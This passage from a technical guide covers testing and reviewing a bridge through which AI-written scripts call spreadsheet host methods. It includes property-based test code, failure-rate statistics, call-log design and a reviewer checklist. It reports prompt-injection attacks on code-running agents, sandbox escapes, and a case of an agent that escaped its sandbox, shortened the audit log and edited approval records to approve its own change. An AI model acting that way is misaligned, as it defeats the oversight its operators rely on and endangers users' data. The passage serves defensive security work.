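    return billed <= limit && run.budget === limit - billed;
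  }), { numRuns: 1_000 });

// Rule 2: for any list of permitted methods and any names a script sends,
// the host executes only listed methods and answers other names with "unknown method".
const names = fc.oneof(fc.constantFrom(...methods.keys(), "constructor", "__proto__"), fc.string());
await fc.assert(fc.asyncProperty(
  fc.subarray([...methods.keys()]), fc.array(names),
  async (listed, sent) => {
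    const { run, executed } = makeTestRun(listed), replies = [];
    const dispatch = makeDispatcher(run), port = { postMessage: reply => replies.push(reply) };
    for (const [id, method] of sent.entries())
      await dispatch(port, { id, method, args: sampleArgs.get(method) ?? "{}" });
    return executed.every(name => listed.includes(name)) && replies.every(
      ({ id, error }) => listed.includes(sent[id]) || error === "unknown method");
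  }), { numRuns: 1_000 });
```

`useProvider` installs the stand-in for the model provider, `makeTestRun` creates a run whose stand-ins record every method that executes, and `sampleArgs` is a `Map` of valid arguments.

In the first rule, the stand-in keeps its own total of charges, because a test that read only `run.budget` would compare the host's arithmetic with itself. The total never goes down, so one check at the end covers the whole run. The scheduler described in fast-check's *Race conditions* makes the replies arrive in varying orders. If someone puts an `await` between the host's budget check and the subtraction, the simplest failing case has two calls and a limit of $0.02.

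The second rule requires the exact refusal because an inherited function might run and then throw an error. The script would then receive "the call failed", which looks like a refusal even though something executed. Random text almost never spells `constructor`, so the test adds such names explicitly. For arguments, fast-check has generated objects with keys such as `__proto__` and `toString` more often since version 3.1.0, according to its *Detect prototype pollution automatically* (2023).

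The rarer the fault, the more inputs are needed to find it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) measured how well such tests detect small bugs introduced on purpose. Of the bugs the tests found, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs. Tests that look for exceptions, check types or check membership of a collection, as the second rule does, were over 19 times more effective than other kinds.

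Some security faults appear only on rare inputs. Kiro's *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found* describes model-written code that stored API keys by provider name. The test checked that a saved key came back unchanged, and it failed on trial 75, when the random provider name was `__proto__`. If one input in 75 triggers a bug, a test with 20 random inputs misses it with probability (74/75)²⁰, or about 76%. A test with a thousand inputs almost never misses it, and it runs quickly if it doesn't call a real service.

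*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) has an AI agent write property-based tests for Python libraries, and tells the agent that a failure on unvalidated input is a false alarm if every caller validates first. That exemption doesn't apply to the bridge, because scripts can bypass the stubs and send it unvalidated input.

Other faults appear only after several steps in a particular order. In model-based testing, fast-check generates sequences of actions and compares the system with a much simpler model. For `sendReport`, the actions could be requesting a report, approving it, clicking "Approve" again, editing the sheet and stopping the run. The model only needs to store which text the user approved and whether it has been sent. The mail server should receive only approved text, and each approved message at most once, whatever the sequence.

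### What 300 clean runs show

Random messages don't resemble the scripts the assistant will write, so the developers should also run scripts from the assistant itself. They could collect 300 varied user requests, have the assistant write a script for each, and run the scripts on a copy of the data. They need to define failure in advance, for example as a write outside `Summary` or a charge above the limit.

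Suppose none of the 300 fails. If each script fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If 300 test scripts all run without a failure, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. At 10,000 runs a day, there could still be up to 100 failures daily. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 scripts without a failure.

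The scripts also have to be independent. If the 300 requests are variations on 20 templates, and scripts from the same template tend to fail together, the effective sample size is closer to 20 and the bound is about 14%. One failure among 300 independent scripts would raise the bound to about 1.6%. After fixing the fault, the developers should draw new scripts, since they designed the fix around the old ones.

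The bound doesn't cover attackers, who don't pick scripts at random. In Monty's first public contest, one participant escaped by using a memory error that occurred when the interpreter cleaned up a list while sorting it, as Hewitt explains. A random sample of 300 of the contest's 1.5 million requests would very probably have contained no escape, and the formula would have put the failure rate below 1%, even though an attack using such a flaw can work every time once the attacker knows of it.

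Two kinds of test imitate an attacker more closely. *Bounded Agents* (2026) assumes that the attacker already controls the model and inserts the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result depends on the permission checks, not on how well the model resists. *Sapien* (2026) gives an AI agent the policy and a goal, and counts the attack as successful if the agent finds any permitted sequence of calls that achieves the goal. For the spreadsheet, the goal could be to get one customer's email address to an outside recipient using only the five methods.

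### The call log and its warning signs

The call log has seven fields. Here are six entries, from the complaint report and a later run:

| Run | No. | Method | Arguments | Decision | Cost | Result state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | `readRows` | Customers, rows 1 to 200 | allowed | $0 | finished |
| 81 | 2 | `askModel` | prompt of 1,200 tokens | allowed | $0.0048 | finished |
| 81 | 3 | `writeCells` | Summary, A1, one cell | allowed | $0 | finished |
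| 81 | 4 | `drawChart` | bar chart by region | allowed | $0 | finished |
| 81 | 5 | `sendReport` | complaints, sales-team | allowed, user approved | $0 | finished |
| 82 | 1 | `readRows` | Salaries, rows 1 to 200 | refused, not permitted | $0 | never started |

The decision and the result state need separate fields because the host can allow a call that then fails.

Cloudflare's Code Mode keeps a similar record without a cost field. It also stores the script's code with each run, which is worth copying because the code often explains an odd call. By default, its runtime keeps the records of only 50 finished runs. At 10,000 runs a day, those records would cover about seven minutes if all the spreadsheet's runs shared one runtime. The host should copy its log to separate storage that no script or host method can edit. In *Names Are Not Objects*, an agent without its sandbox shortened the audit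 log and edited the approval records to approve its own change.

For dashboards, the host should count refusals by reason, not by requested method name, because a script could otherwise create thousands of categories by inventing names. Pydantic (2026) designed Monty's metrics this way, so that no value a script chooses can become a category.

| Sign | Possible causes | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
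| a rising share of runs with a refused call | a new model that guesses method names, or someone probing the bridge | the reasons for refusal |
| a run that spends close to its $0.50 limit | a loop that calls the model for every row | the script's code |
| many runs for one user request | scripts that fail and get rewritten | the error before each rewrite |
| window messages that imitate bridge calls | a script trying to avoid its port | which run was active |
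| calls that start and never finish | a crash, or a method with no time limit | the outside service's own records |
| approvals within a second or two | users who no longer read the prompts | how many prompts each user sees |

The first row counts runs rather than calls because one faulty script with 200 refused calls would distort a share of calls. A run that has used $0.40 has made about 83 calls of the usual size, while the complaint report needs only one.

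An agent that keeps rewriting a failed script can waste money even if every run stays within its budget. In an experiment by Felendler and colleagues, a tool's description included an instruction to refresh the session after connecting to a database. Refreshing cancelled the connection, so every script failed and the agent kept writing new ones without end. The spreadsheet needs a limit on runs per user request as well as on calls per run.

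### Published audits and evaluations

Most published evaluations from 2025 and 2026 test one part of this kind of bridge, and few test the model-written scripts, the sandbox and the list of host methods together.

The security tests by Felendler and colleagues are among the closest to a test of this kind of bridge. They identified 16 classes of attack on agents that run code and demonstrated four. The demonstrations used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with a database server, and one component was hostile at a time. None of the four attacks needed to break the sandbox. In one, a planted file description contained an instruction to reverse the user's condition, so when the user asked for everyone with access to door C, the agent returned the people without access and reported success. A bridge would log that query as an ordinary permitted call. The experiments show that such attacks can work on those two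 older models, but not how often they would work in practice.

*Bounded Agents* reports the more demanding test of permission checks, in which the attacker's call was inserted into 609 runs and 18 attacks (3.0%) got through. In a separate comparison on the same benchmark, its system and an earlier one, Progent, both stopped every attack and completed similar shares of the legitimate tasks. These systems check an agent's tool calls one at a time, much as a dispatcher does, but the tests didn't include a script that could send hundreds of calls or malformed messages.

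Results for coding agents are worse. In *Names Are Not Objects*, a conventional defence with a list of allowed commands and a sandbox stopped 8 of the 74 attacks. It stopped none of the eight in which the agent planted a file that the developer later ran outside the sandbox. Vaughan (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describes the same pattern in commercial products. The security company Pillar found seven ways around the sandboxes of four coding agents, and the common weakness was a trusted program that later executed something the agent had written. The spreadsheet's scripts, unlike coding agents, can't write files that other software runs. The nearest equivalents in the spreadsheet are saved charts and scheduled reports.

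Sandboxes have had the most public testing. eSecurity Planet's *DEF CON 34* reports on seven products that ran untrusted Python through Pyodide. The products restricted dangerous Python modules, but all seven left open the same path into the surrounding JavaScript program. Researchers' reports led to four registered vulnerabilities, with severity scores from 8.3 to 9.9.

Monty's later record is better. According to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, nobody escaped in the second round, which began at the end of May 2026, although participants reported crashes and faults in the resource limits. A third round in August offered up to $20,000. A round without escapes is good evidence about the interpreter, but not about the functions a host connects to it. An attacker who wanted customer data from the spreadsheet might have more success exploiting a carelessly written `sendReport`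 than the interpreter.

Evidence on usefulness is stronger. Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes* reports 5,276 graded runs with five applications and eight models. On long tasks, seven of the models succeeded more often with scripts in Monty than with plain tool calls, and the eighth scored 100% both ways. So restricting scripts to a list of functions doesn't have to make them less capable, but the benchmark didn't test attacks.

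With so little outside evidence, a team has to rely mainly on its own tests and review.

### Ten questions for the reviewer

Someone who didn't write the bridge should answer these questions from the code and the test results. A "no" to any of them is a reason to delay release.

1. Is the message channel the script's only way out of the sandbox, in every browser and server the product supports?
2. Does each run have its own port, permissions, budget and log?
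3. Does every method on the list serve a known user task, with no general method such as `fetch` or `runQuery` among them?
4. Does the host check the size, shape and range of all arguments before any other code uses them?
5. Does the host itself supply the user, the document, the credentials and the address of every outside service?
6. Does text from a script always remain data, and never become host code, HTML or a formula?
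7. Does the host reserve the maximum cost of each paid call in the same step as the budget check?
8. Has someone listed every place that scripts can write to, and every feature that later reads, runs or sends what is there?
9. Can the host stop a script in the middle of a loop, refuse its later calls and still record how calls in progress ended?
10. Does each test fail when someone removes the check it covers?

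Tests alone may not answer questions 4 and 6, because a dangerous function may be in code that no test input reaches. OWASP's *WSTG*, a guide to testing web applications, recommends searching the code for functions that merge or clone nested records and confirming that they reject keys such as `__proto__`.

Some later changes can turn a "yes" into a "no" without touching the dispatcher:

| Change | Questions to answer again |
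|---|---|
| a new method, or a new argument on an existing one | 3, 4, 5 and 8 |
| a new operator or field in the chart spec | 4, 6 and 8 |
| a new feature that reads cells scripts can write, such as a scheduled report | 8 |
| a looser content policy or a newly allowed domain | 1 |
| a new model provider, price or token limit | 5 and 7 |
| nested runs or overlapping calls | 2, 7 and 9 |
| a new version of the sandbox or the bridge library | 1, 4, 9 and 10 |

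The last row applies even to a changed import. Cloudflare's library exports a `resolveProvider` function from two places. The version for the AI SDK, a popular toolkit, checks arguments against their schemas when it can, but the version in the main package doesn't. A developer who tidied up the imports could therefore switch the checks off.

Changing the model behind the assistant makes the result from the 300 scripts out of date, because the new model will write different scripts. It doesn't require a new review, because the bridge treats every script as hostile whichever model wrote it.
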